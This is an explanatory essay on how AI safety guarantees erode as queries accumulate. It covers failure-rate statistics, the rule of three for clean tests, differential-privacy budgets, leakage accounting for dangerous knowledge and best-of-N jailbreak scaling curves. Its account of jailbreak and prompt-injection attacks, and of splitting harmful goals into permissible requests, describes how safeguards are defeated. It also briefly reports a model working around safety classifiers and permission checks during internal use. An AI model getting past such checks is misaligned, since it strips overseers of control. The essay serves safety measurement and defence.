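# How safety guarantees weaken under repeated queries, and how to budget for it

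## How a safety guarantee weakens as queries add up

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a stated bound on the rate or probability of a specified kind of failure. Developers usually support it by sending the system a few hundred or a few thousand test queries, counting the failures and publishing the rate. The system then receives far more queries in use than it did in testing. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* cites OpenAI's figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for its chatbot, ChatGPT. A failure that occurs once in ten thousand queries will usually not appear in a test of two thousand, but at that volume it could still occur every day.

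### Three guarantees

Developers and their customers commonly rely on three guarantees: that a model refuses harmful requests, that a test score is accurate, and that a monitor catches misuse.

Refusal rates usually describe single requests. For Claude Fable 5.1, a language model of September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded to harmful requests without assisting the harm, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. It was 94.67% through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, without the standing instructions that the chat site adds. The per-attempt failure rate, meaning the probability that a single query produces a failure, was therefore about 0.5% on claude.ai and 5.3% through the API. Both figures exclude the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, and the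 grading was deliberately strict. Many of the failing responses discouraged the harmful act but gave too much procedural detail. The figures are already dated, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

The same system card shows that a low attack success rate may hold only for the attacker tested. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, built an automated attacker for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model reads while it works. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of the attacker's attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded against the same model on the same 40 scenarios, about 34 times the earlier rate. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as an unrealistically favourable case for the attacking side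 because it trained on the test scenarios, but the weaker attacker did too. Developers can also make a test score misleading by checking version after version against one test set until the model fits it, so they keep a held-out test set, data that they use only for scoring.

In July 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new monitoring classifier, a program that screens traffic for misuse, blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it should refuse, and this one had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the models. At a block rate of exactly 99%, someone who tried the technique a hundred times would get through once on average.

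### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that each query fails with probability p, and that the queries are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. One query passes safely with probability 1 − p. Two queries both pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N queries all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

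1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the product Np. The chance is 1% when Np is 0.01, 9.5% when Np is 0.1, 63% when Np is 1, and 95% when Np is 3. A system that fails on average once in a million queries therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once over a million queries. The classifier with a 1% miss rate reaches the same 63% after 100 independent tries.

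Lowering the chance that each query succeeds raises the number of queries an attacker needs, roughly in proportion. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If tries were independent, an attacker would need about six times as many against Astra for the same chance of success, but ten tries would still give a 59% chance of at least one success against the model's own refusals. OpenAI places classifiers and other defences behind those refusals.

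Real attempts follow the formula only roughly. Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 2 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. At that average rate, the formula predicts that 13% of scenarios fail within 200 attempts. Two of the 14 did, or 14%, but two successes are too few to confirm the prediction. In the coding scenarios, 9.26% of the weaker attacker's attempts succeeded. At that rate, practically no scenario should survive 200 attempts, yet 9 of the 40 did. Using the average p in the formula overstates how many targets will fail when some are harder to attack than others.

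The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. This fact, called the union bound, holds whether or not the events are independent. If N queries each fail with probability at most p, the chance of at least one failure is therefore at most Np. The sum counts cases where two queries fail together twice, so it can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The bound is useless when Np is large (at Np = 1 it gives 100%, against 63% for independent queries), but when Np is small it is close to the figure for independent queries. A developer can hold the total risk to 1% over a billion queries by keeping Np at or below 0.01, which means a p of at most 10^-11, or one in 100 billion.

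Multiplying N by p also gives the expected number of failures, again without assuming independence, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to forecast incidents in ordinary use. The forecast depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Across 9,000 answers per model, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of cases, while Gemma produced almost none but had a much higher rate, 14.14%, of answers that should have been refusals. Even a very low rate can produce a sizeable number of failures. During internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions, counting only those the monitoring caught.

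### What a clean test can establish

A required p of 10^-11 is very hard to confirm. Suppose testers send n independent queries and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when np is about 3. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower.

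Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to published safety tests. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the ceiling on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, the ceiling is 0.14%. A model that fails once in 1,000 queries still has a 59% chance of completing the 520-prompt test without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has an 81% chance of doing so on the 2,100-prompt test.

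Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A model with a failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts cleanly, so modest tests are good evidence against common failures. Rare failures are where they fall short, and those are the ones that large query volumes bring out. Combining the rule of three with the union bound shows by how much:

| Clean tests | 95% ceiling on p | Queries covered at 1% total risk |
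|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 1 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 7 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 330 |
| 3 × 10^11 | 10^-11 | 1 billion |

Showing that the total risk is at most 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure for each query covered. Confirming a failure rate of 10^-11 per query would take about 300 billion such tests, or about 120 days of all ChatGPT messages at the volume above, and every answer would have to be graded correctly.

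Even these figures overstate how much the usual test shows, because they assume independent prompts. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model tends to respond to similar prompts in similar ways. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. These prompts carry only about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would, so 520 of them would count as roughly 150 independent ones.

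A clean test also limits the failure rate in use only if the test queries resemble the queries in use. If the failures occur on requests that testers rarely tried but users send constantly, a clean test puts no ceiling on that rate, however large n is. The programmer Willison (2026) discussed this kind of gap in connection with 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. By the rule of three, those attempts would bound the success rate of similar ones at 0.05%. That is consistent with Willison's view that they provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

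*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents an alternative to counting failures, a method that computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful output. In one run on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, ordinary sampling found no failures and could only show that the rate was below 26%. With the same amount of generated text, the new method proved that the rate was at least 3.6 × 10^-34. This shows the rate isn't zero, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

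### Three ways in which queries accumulate

So far, N has counted chances for the same failure to occur. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack-specific prompt. About 42% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. The attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N tries, so this model's ASR@100 was about 42%. The value of p can't be determined from this figure, because a uniform failure rate of about 0.5% per try would produce it, but so would a mixture in which 21 requests fail often and 29 never fail. Testers who ask each question only a few times may miss the problem. In *Evaluating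 Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates were near zero with a few samples per prompt and settled only after moderate repetition.

Repeated queries also let the sender learn from the answers. An adaptive querier is a person or program that chooses each query based on earlier answers. Anthropic tests its cyber safeguards with an automated adaptive attacker, which gets up to 400 calls to the model, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. With an adaptive querier, p may change from one query to the next. The union bound still holds if p is an upper limit on the failure rate of every query, whatever came before it, but a rate measured on a fixed list of prompts does not establish that limit.

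Adaptive testing changes the counting on the tester's side as well. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each conditioned on the last, has run one trial and not a hundred. For a single failed campaign, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% ceiling on the success rate of such campaigns of 95%, which is next to no information. (Kaur adds that a campaign can still be strong evidence if testers know that it nearly always succeeds against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones.)

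Harm can also come from combining answers that are each permissible. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. According to Anthropic, ten of them consisted of requests that its policy permits individually, and the model was never shown the overall objective. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one only with a second, less capable model supplying critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results alone. The practical damage may therefore be slight, but the arithmetic fails for any harm of this kind. If every answer is permissible, p is zero under the refusal guarantee, so Np is zero for any number of queries, even when the combination is harmful. Bounding the combined harm requires a measure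 of how much each answer contributes to it. Privacy researchers developed such a measure for statistics about people.

### Query budgets

A query budget is the number of queries, or the total risk, that an operator allows before it must stop access or renew the protection because the guarantee no longer holds. In the simplest case, the operator uses the union bound and divides the tolerable total risk by p, the chance of failure per query. If p is one in a million and the tolerable total risk is 1%, the budget is 10,000 queries. An operator can increase the budget by lowering p, but this usually inconveniences ordinary users somewhat. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned its safeguards conservatively at launch, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, though on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

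There are four competing views of how to budget for repeated queries. In privacy theory, every answer uses up part of a fixed limit, and access must end when the limit is reached. Researchers who study the statistics of repeated attacks expect risk to rise along a predictable curve, though the curve can change with the attack. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that prompt injection can turn slow polynomial growth in attack success into exponential growth. Researchers who study reused test sets think scores mostly stay reliable even after many developers have consulted the same data. Companies that run AI services rely on limits on users, which depend on recognising when several queries come from the same person. OpenAI, for example, has worked on safeguards that handle context across conversations, and treats accounts it considers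 higher risk more conservatively.

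## The view that every answer uses up part of a fixed limit

A statistical database holds records about individual people but answers only questions about groups. A hospital might tell researchers how many of its patients carry a gene, but not whether a particular patient does. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, show how easily this protection can fail. Suppose someone asks how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each total is harmless on its own, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

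Answers about groups can reveal facts about individuals, even if the data holder refuses questions that single people out. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer who sees a regularly updated count of employees in cancer treatment. If the count goes up on the day someone joins the company, the employer can guess that the new employee is in treatment. Privacy researchers concluded that every useful answer reveals some private information and that the amounts add up. A data holder therefore has to set a limit on the total, and must stop answering, or answer less accurately, as the total approaches it. Some researchers think AI companies should treat dangerous knowledge the same way.

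### Reconstructing a database from its answers

Dinur and Nissim started this line of work with *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003), which showed that someone who gets enough sufficiently accurate answers can reconstruct nearly all of a database, even if every answer is slightly wrong.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the argument with a database of n people, each of whom has one secret, a yes or a no. The attacker knows everything else about them. For every possible group of these people, the attacker asks how many have a yes, and the data holder gives the count with an error of up to 5% of n. The attacker then looks for any list of secrets that fits all the answers to within that error. Any such list is right about at least 80% of the people. If it were wrong about more than 20% of them, it would be wrong in the same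 direction, say no instead of yes, about more than 10%. Those people form a group that the attacker has asked about, and the list's count for that group would differ from the true count by more than 10% of n. But both counts are within 5% of n of the data holder's answer, so they can differ by at most 10% of n.

This attack needs 2^n questions, which is about 10^30 for 100 people. Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs a number of random questions proportional to n, but it works only if the errors are well below the square root of n. In a database of a million people, that means errors well below 1,000, or 0.1% of the people. Such attacks are practical. According to Cohen and colleagues, the US Census Bureau demonstrated one in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data from the 2020 census.

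### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's record can affect what a data holder releases. Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much an answer or set of answers can reveal, and smaller values are safer. At an epsilon of 0.01, e^ε is about 1.01, so one person's record can make any outcome at most about 1% more likely.

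Data holders usually meet the condition by adding random noise. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise can be drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with an average size of 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, the published count is off by about 100 on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of a million people, but it makes a count of 50 useless.

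The bound holds regardless of the attacker's prior knowledge or computing power. Earlier methods lacked this property. Dwork and Roth recall that Netflix published viewing histories without names, and that researchers identified some subscribers by matching them with public film ratings. A differentially private release limits what a person's record adds to such a match, even if the matching data appears years later.

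### How the costs add up

Composition is how bounds for single answers combine into a bound for many. In basic composition, k answers with an epsilon of ε each have a total epsilon of kε. This is because if each answer can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, k independent answers can change it by a factor of at most (e^ε)^k = e^(kε). By this rule, 10,000 answers at an epsilon of 0.01 each have a total epsilon of 100. The permitted factor is then e^100, or about 10^43, which is too large to give any protection.

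Advanced composition gives a much smaller total if the data holder accepts a small probability d that the loss exceeds the bound:

total ε = ε × √(2k ln(1/d)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For the same 10,000 answers, with d set to one in a million, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.01, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 100.

The total loss is usually well below the sum of the worst-case losses because the answers are noisy. Some point the attacker towards the truth and others away from it, so the losses partly cancel. Suppose a procedure answers a yes-or-no question about one record and gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 50.25% at an epsilon of 0.01. Each true answer adds 0.01 to the evidence for the truth and each false one subtracts 0.01. Of 10,000 answers, about 5,025 will be true and 4,975 false, which leaves a net loss of about 0.5, with a standard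 deviation of 1. The loss reaches 100 only if all 10,000 answers are true, which has a probability of about 10^-2989. Steinke makes the same point with an example about noisy counts, in which the worst total loss occurs only if all k noise terms are positive, which has a probability of 2^-k.

This procedure is also the worst case. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) cites a theorem that anyone can reproduce the output of any ε-differentially private procedure on two neighbouring databases by processing answers of this kind. The remaining overestimate of the total comes from the formula. For the 10,000 answers above, a more exact calculation gives about 4.9. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) compares the rules on similar examples and finds that advanced composition gives totals about 30–40% above the best possible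 ones.

The practical meaning of a total depends on the attack. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives a formula for an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a certain person's record is in the data. The last column below applies this formula to the totals from advanced composition.

| Answers at ε = 0.01 | Total ε, basic | Total ε, advanced (d = 10^-6) | Ceiling on a correct guess |
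|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 26.7 | about 100% |

Even 6.3 is therefore a weak guarantee. If the data holder wants a total epsilon of at most 1, basic composition allows 100 answers and advanced composition about 337. The alternative is to make every answer noisier. To give 10,000 answers within a total of 1, the noise must average 10,000 by the basic rule and about 540 by the advanced one. Better accounting makes the budget last longer, but the budget still runs out. (For fewer than about 28 answers at this epsilon, the basic rule gives the smaller total.)

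### Stopping when the budget runs out

Both rules hold for an adaptive querier, but they assume that someone has fixed the number of questions and the epsilon of each in advance. Real analysts may instead keep asking until something interesting turns up, or use a larger epsilon to get a more accurate answer when an earlier one looks promising.

Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter is a stopping rule that signals after each answer whether to continue or halt, so that access ends before the loss exceeds a total budget the data holder has set. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and instead gives an upper bound on the loss so far after each answer.

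The obvious way to build either tool is to put the epsilons used so far into a composition formula. Rogers and colleagues proved that this works for basic composition. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) states the resulting filter for pure differential privacy, the version without d. The filter allows any sequence of queries, with any epsilons, as long as the epsilons add up to no more than the budget.

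The shortcut fails with advanced composition. That formula allows a small chance of a large loss after a number of answers fixed beforehand. An analyst who sees the answers can stop, or use more of the privacy budget, when the loss happens to be high. Rogers and colleagues found a valid filter that matches advanced composition except for larger constants. They also proved that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse than a filter, by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the database. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later gave a filter that matches advanced composition, including the constants. Practitioners now mostly use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, whose loss bounds can simply be added even when the analyst chooses them along the way. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes accounting based on this variant as the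 state of the art.

Separate budgets for each analyst still add up. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, proved that analysts who pool and interleave their queries gain nothing beyond ordinary composition. But the total privacy loss grows with the size of the group, which matters if one person can open many accounts.

None of these theorems determines how large the budget should be. Steinke compares it to a sum of money. Whatever the designer spends on accuracy in one part of a system is unavailable for the others, so someone has to judge which parts matter most. The Census Bureau chose a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting data from the 2020 census, which allows a probability ratio of about 300 million. The noise may protect people well against realistic attacks, but the formal guarantee is weak.

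Apple faces a different problem because it repeatedly collects noisy usage data from the same devices, and a lifetime limit would eventually end the collection. Tang and colleagues, who examined the software on Apple's Mac computers in 2017, found that it allowed a total epsilon of up to 16 and renewed this allowance every day. By basic composition, the total could reach 480 over 30 days. A daily reset is sound if each day's data is new and unrelated to earlier data. If the secret stays the same, as with a lasting habit, the losses keep adding up despite the resets. Dangerous technical knowledge is also a secret that stays the same, so a chatbot that resets its users' limits each day controls how fast they can learn it but not how much they eventually learn.

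### From personal data to dangerous knowledge

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) adapted this accounting to language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They compared today's safety filters with early attempts to anonymise data, when data holders deleted names and wrongly assumed that nobody could identify the people in the remaining records. Filters that judge each answer separately have a similar weakness, because a user can sometimes work out a harmful answer from the replies to several harmless questions.

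Their measure, impermissible information leakage, depends on how far the model changes the user's belief. Suppose that a question has a single correct answer, that the answer is dangerous to know, and that the user gives it a probability of p₀ before the conversation and p₁ afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀)

If the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 2 units. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.02, because the user still doubts the answer. The general definition sums this quantity over only the dangerous answers, so convincing the user of something harmless and wrong does not count as leakage.

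A censorship mechanism is a procedure that decides what the user sees in place of the model's own answer. It meets the (k, ε) condition if the expected leakage over k interactions is at most ε, for every possible choice of k queries and every prior belief in a specified collection. Here ε bounds the average change in belief that a set of answers can cause, whereas in differential privacy it bounds a ratio of probabilities in every case.

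Nobody can check every set of k queries to a language model. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start from a mechanism that limits each single answer to ε and prove a bound for k answers that applies when the mechanism takes no account of earlier interactions:

total expected leakage ≤ kε + dependence terms

Each answer after the first adds a dependence term, which measures how strongly that answer is connected with the earlier ones, given what the user believed at the start. If the answers are independent in this sense, the terms are zero and the total is at most kε, as in basic composition. The terms can also make up most of the bound. Suppose one answer gives a random four-digit number and another gives the last four digits of the sum of that number and the code to a safe. Neither answer reveals anything about the code by itself, but anyone who has both can recover the code by subtraction.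 Here kε is zero and the dependence term accounts for the entire leak. To use the bound, an operator would need to estimate these terms for real conversations, which is about as hard as the original problem.

### What the limit costs in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that meets the single-answer limit. The service releases the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. They set t to the permitted leakage per answer divided by the largest expected leakage from any one answer, or to 1 if that ratio is greater than 1.

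Suppose one answer can leak 2 units, and the limit for 50 independent answers is 1 unit in total. Each answer's share of the limit is then 0.02 units. Dividing by 2 gives a t of 0.01, so the service releases only 1 answer in 100. If it allowed 1,000 answers within the same limit, it could release only 1 in 2,000.

If safe replies are worthless to ordinary users, the mechanism reduces the expected value of an answer to a fraction t of what it was, or 1% in this example. A service could limit the damage by applying the mechanism only to risky subjects, but it would first have to recognise them. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under any mechanism that meets their condition, the more a legitimate question overlaps with a dangerous one, the less the service can teach the person who asks it. For example, a toxicologist may need the same facts as a poisoner. Privacy researchers face this trade-off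 too. Dwork and Naor note in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a database that releases nothing is trivially private, so a definition of privacy is only worth having alongside a definition of usefulness.

Even when only 1% of questions get a real answer, the guarantee limits only the average leak. Over 50 questions, the chance that the user gets at least one real answer is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. One such answer can leak 2 units, twice the total allowance. The average stays at 1 only because the user gets nothing the rest of the time. An operator who wants to prevent a single serious disclosure would need to limit this 39% chance, as the union bound does for ordinary failures.

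Mutual information, a common measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, is an average too. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example, worked out here for a random 80-bit key. One system reveals the whole key an eighth of the time and otherwise almost nothing. Another always reveals the first 11 bits. The first system leaks slightly less by mutual information, 10.2 bits against 11. But an attacker has at least a one in eight chance of guessing the key from the first system's output, and only about a one in 6 × 10^20 chance from the second's.

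### Who can know the attacker's beliefs?

Unlike differential privacy, the (k, ε) condition requires an assumption about what the attacker already knows, because the same answer leaks different amounts to different people. Suppose an answer leaves each of several users 90% sure of a dangerous fact. It leaks about 0.5 units to a user who began at 50%, 2 units to one who began at 10%, and 6 units to one who began at 0.1%. As the starting belief approaches zero, the leakage grows without limit.

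The operator therefore has to choose which prior beliefs the guarantee covers. A real attacker may fall outside a narrow collection of beliefs, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Widening the collection increases the worst case, eventually so much that the service can release almost nothing. In the example above, extending the collection from users who begin at 10% to users who begin at 0.1% reduces the release rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300.

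Issa and colleagues partly address this problem with a measure called maximal leakage, which is based on the largest factor by which an output could multiply someone's chance of guessing any secret that depends on the protected data. The designer does not need to know which secret the attacker is after, but must specify the protected data and how the outputs depend on it. This is straightforward for a password, but it is unclear how one would begin to do it for all the information about toxins in a language model.

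The two fields also protect different things. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result. Under differential privacy, this isn't a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record. Differential privacy is designed to hide facts about individuals while letting general facts through. Dangerous technical knowledge is mostly general. It tends to appear in many documents, so removing one of them changes little, and a model trained with differential privacy could still explain it to anyone who asked.

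### What fails when queries are adaptive

The non-adaptive bound of Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the mechanism has no access to the history, because a user can always open a new conversation. Zhu and colleagues explain why the obvious alternative, limiting the leakage of each answer and adding up the limits, can fail. The limit on the second answer is normally calculated for an attacker who has seen nothing yet, but by then the attacker has used the first answer to choose the second question. For example, if only one of 1,000 possible questions exposes a secret, an attacker who picks at random learns very little per question on average. But if an earlier answer shows which question to ask, the next answer leaks the whole secret.

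*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) has the same gap. It found that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks, but its proof of the minimum number of queries caps each answer's leakage separately.

One remedy is to make the limit hold for every belief the attacker could have reached. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work along these lines either gave a total that grew with the square of the number of queries or needed so much noise that the answers lost much of their value. In their own method, the operator updates the probability of every possible secret by Bayes' rule after each answer, as an ideal attacker would, and then chooses the noise for the next answer to suit the updated probabilities. The total leakage is then at most the sum of the limits for each answer, even against an attacker who plans every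 question. The method doesn't give a tighter total, as advanced composition does, because average information adds up.

They tested the method on classifiers, programs that sort images or text into categories. The secret was which of 128 overlapping sets of examples the classifier had been trained on, with each example in exactly half of the sets. When all 128 versions of the classifier agree on an answer, it reveals nothing about the training set and needs practically no noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the system was right 87.79% of the time with a limit of 2^-32 units of information per answer. After a million answers, an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a given example was in the training set was at most 51.08%, compared with 50% at the start. With a looser limit of 2^-16 per answer, the attacker's chance was at most 76.9% after 10,000 answers, and after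 a million there was no guarantee left.

Zhu and colleagues also used 210,000 protected answers to label public images, then trained a new classifier on the labeled images. Since this classifier learned about the private data only through those answers, anyone can query it any number of times without using up more of the privacy limit. It was right 91.86% of the time, and the ceiling on guessing stayed at 50.49%.

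*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) extended the method to language models, where every token (a word or part of a word) counts as an answer. It compared the method with PMixED, an older system that divides a fixed differential privacy budget over the planned length of the text. Longer texts leave less of the budget for each token, which moves PMixED's output closer to that of a public model that never saw the private data. At a million tokens, PMixED kept only 1–3% of the benefit of the private data, while the new method kept 98%. The actual leakage was about 17% of the amount recorded by the new method's accounting, so a budget based on that accounting would end access roughly six times too early.

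Their work also gives a reason for caution about using such methods for safety. They made some versions of the model memorise a planted string, then ran the system at a setting where an attacker could not tell whether the version in use had memorised it. The system still produced the string at essentially the same rate. The method hid where the string came from but did not stop the system from producing it. Hiding the source is part of protecting a patient's record, but instructions that could help someone cause harm are just as dangerous whatever their source.

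The method of Zhu and colleagues also depends on the operator creating the attacker's uncertainty. The operator drew the training set at random from 128 known possibilities, so the attacker's starting belief is known exactly, and the attacker has no other way to learn the secret. An AI company can arrange something similar for its own training records, and related methods protect test sets from developers who query them repeatedly. The company cannot do this for chemistry or computer security, because users start with different knowledge and can consult books or other models between questions. Bounds that hold under adaptive queries therefore exist for training data, but finding such bounds for dangerous knowledge appears to be an open problem.

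## The view that risk rises with attempts along a predictable curve

Researchers who study repeated attacks measure ASR@N, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N tries. This is a narrower question than the one privacy theorists ask, which is how much dangerous knowledge an answer carries. Because the researchers rely on experiments, they cannot prove that their results hold for every attacker. But they have found that ASR@N often rises along a smooth curve, and that testers can predict the later part of the curve from the beginning. If they are right, a developer who publishes a single refusal rate has reported only the first point on the curve and should report the rest.

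### The first curves

Best-of-N sampling means submitting N versions of one request and keeping any success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for safety tests. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 8B, along with two systems that had extra defences. Each model received up to 10,000 versions of every written request, and models that accept images or speech received up to 7,200 versions in those forms. The variations were random and superficial, and they did not depend on earlier answers.

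After 10,000 tries, the success rate was 89% for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the testers asked once, without any variation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one in 159 requests (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. Success rates ranged from 25% to 88% across six models for images, and from 59% to 87% across four models for speech. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, though the shape of the curve has stayed relevant for longer.

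Hughes and colleagues found that the results for most models fitted the formula

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between models. This is a power law, meaning that one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. With natural logarithms, these two points give a b of about 0.28 and an a of about 3.2, and the formula then puts the success rate after 1,000 tries at about 62%. Each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR).

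Hughes and colleagues also used the formula to predict final success rates from the first 1,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than being too high.

Luck explains much of the attack's success. Written versions that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time when the testers resubmitted them. The search had succeeded mostly by making many attempts, not by finding a reliable way past the safeguards.

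### Why the curve rises slowly

If each try has the same chance of success, the share of requests for which every try has failed should shrink exponentially, by the same factor with each additional try. A power law declines far more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues did follow the exponential rule, and that the power law appeared only when they averaged over requests of unequal difficulty.

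Suppose a third of the requests in a test succeed half the time, a third succeed once in 100 tries, and a third once in 10,000. The average success rate for a single try is 17%. If every request had that rate, nearly all of them would succeed within 100 tries. In the mixed set, 37% succeed within 10 tries, 55% within 100, 70% within 1,000 and 88% within 10,000. The easy requests succeed almost at once, and after that the curve depends on the harder ones. Each request's success rate stays the same throughout the test, but the requests that have not yet succeeded are increasingly the hard ones.

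Difficulty seems to depend partly on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests for each model by the number of tries each needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 (1 would mean identical order). The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with the circuit breaking defence, which suggests that this defence protects a different set of requests.

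Unequal difficulty produces a power law only if enough requests have extremely low success rates, in the right proportions. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N exactly when the distribution of single-try success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Llama 3 8B did not meet this condition because every request succeeded within the number of tries allowed, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

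### A formula for the whole curve

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a method of prediction. They assume that each request has its own fixed success rate p, and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

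p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average success rate for one try is α/(α + β).

A request with rate p survives N independent tries with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the average share that survives, multiply this by the density and integrate over p. The multiplication only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is B(α, β + N), and the surviving share is

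1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The constant B can be written with the gamma function, Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole: B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β). Substituting this gives

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

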